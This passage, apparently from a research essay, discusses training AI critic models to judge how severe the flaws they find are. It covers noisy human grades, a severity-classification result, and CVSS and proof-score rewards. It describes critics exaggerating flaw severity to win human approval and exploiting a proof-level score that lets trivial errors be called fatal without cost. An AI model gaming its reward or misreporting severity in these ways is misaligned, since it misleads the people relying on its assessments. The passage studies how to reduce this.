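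The independent grades will also contain errors. These partly cancel out over many flaws if graders are as likely to go too high as too low, but if graders tend to go too high, as they may have with the e-mail flaw in the bug bounty study, the critic will learn to do the same. Feng and colleagues trained four small models on agreed severity scores, and the best chose the right level for 56% of reports, compared with 50% for the best model that only had instructions. The 56% figure is optimistic because they used the test reports to choose the training settings.

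Researchers have tried parts of this idea. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* describes a reward based on how far a model's answers to the CVSS questions are from the correct ones. For example, if an attack works over a network and the model says it requires local access, the answer is off by two steps out of a possible three. But that model only assesses known vulnerabilities, and it wouldn't gain human approval by exaggerating. The score reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2* is closer to a severity penalty for a critic, since treating a minor error as fatal lowers the proof's score from 0.5 to 0 and halves the reward. But the score covers the whole proof, so a critic that has found one fatal error can also call a trivial one fatal without changing the score. Nobody appears to have trained a critic on human approval, penalized it for misjudging the severity of each flaw, and measured whether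 it exaggerated less.
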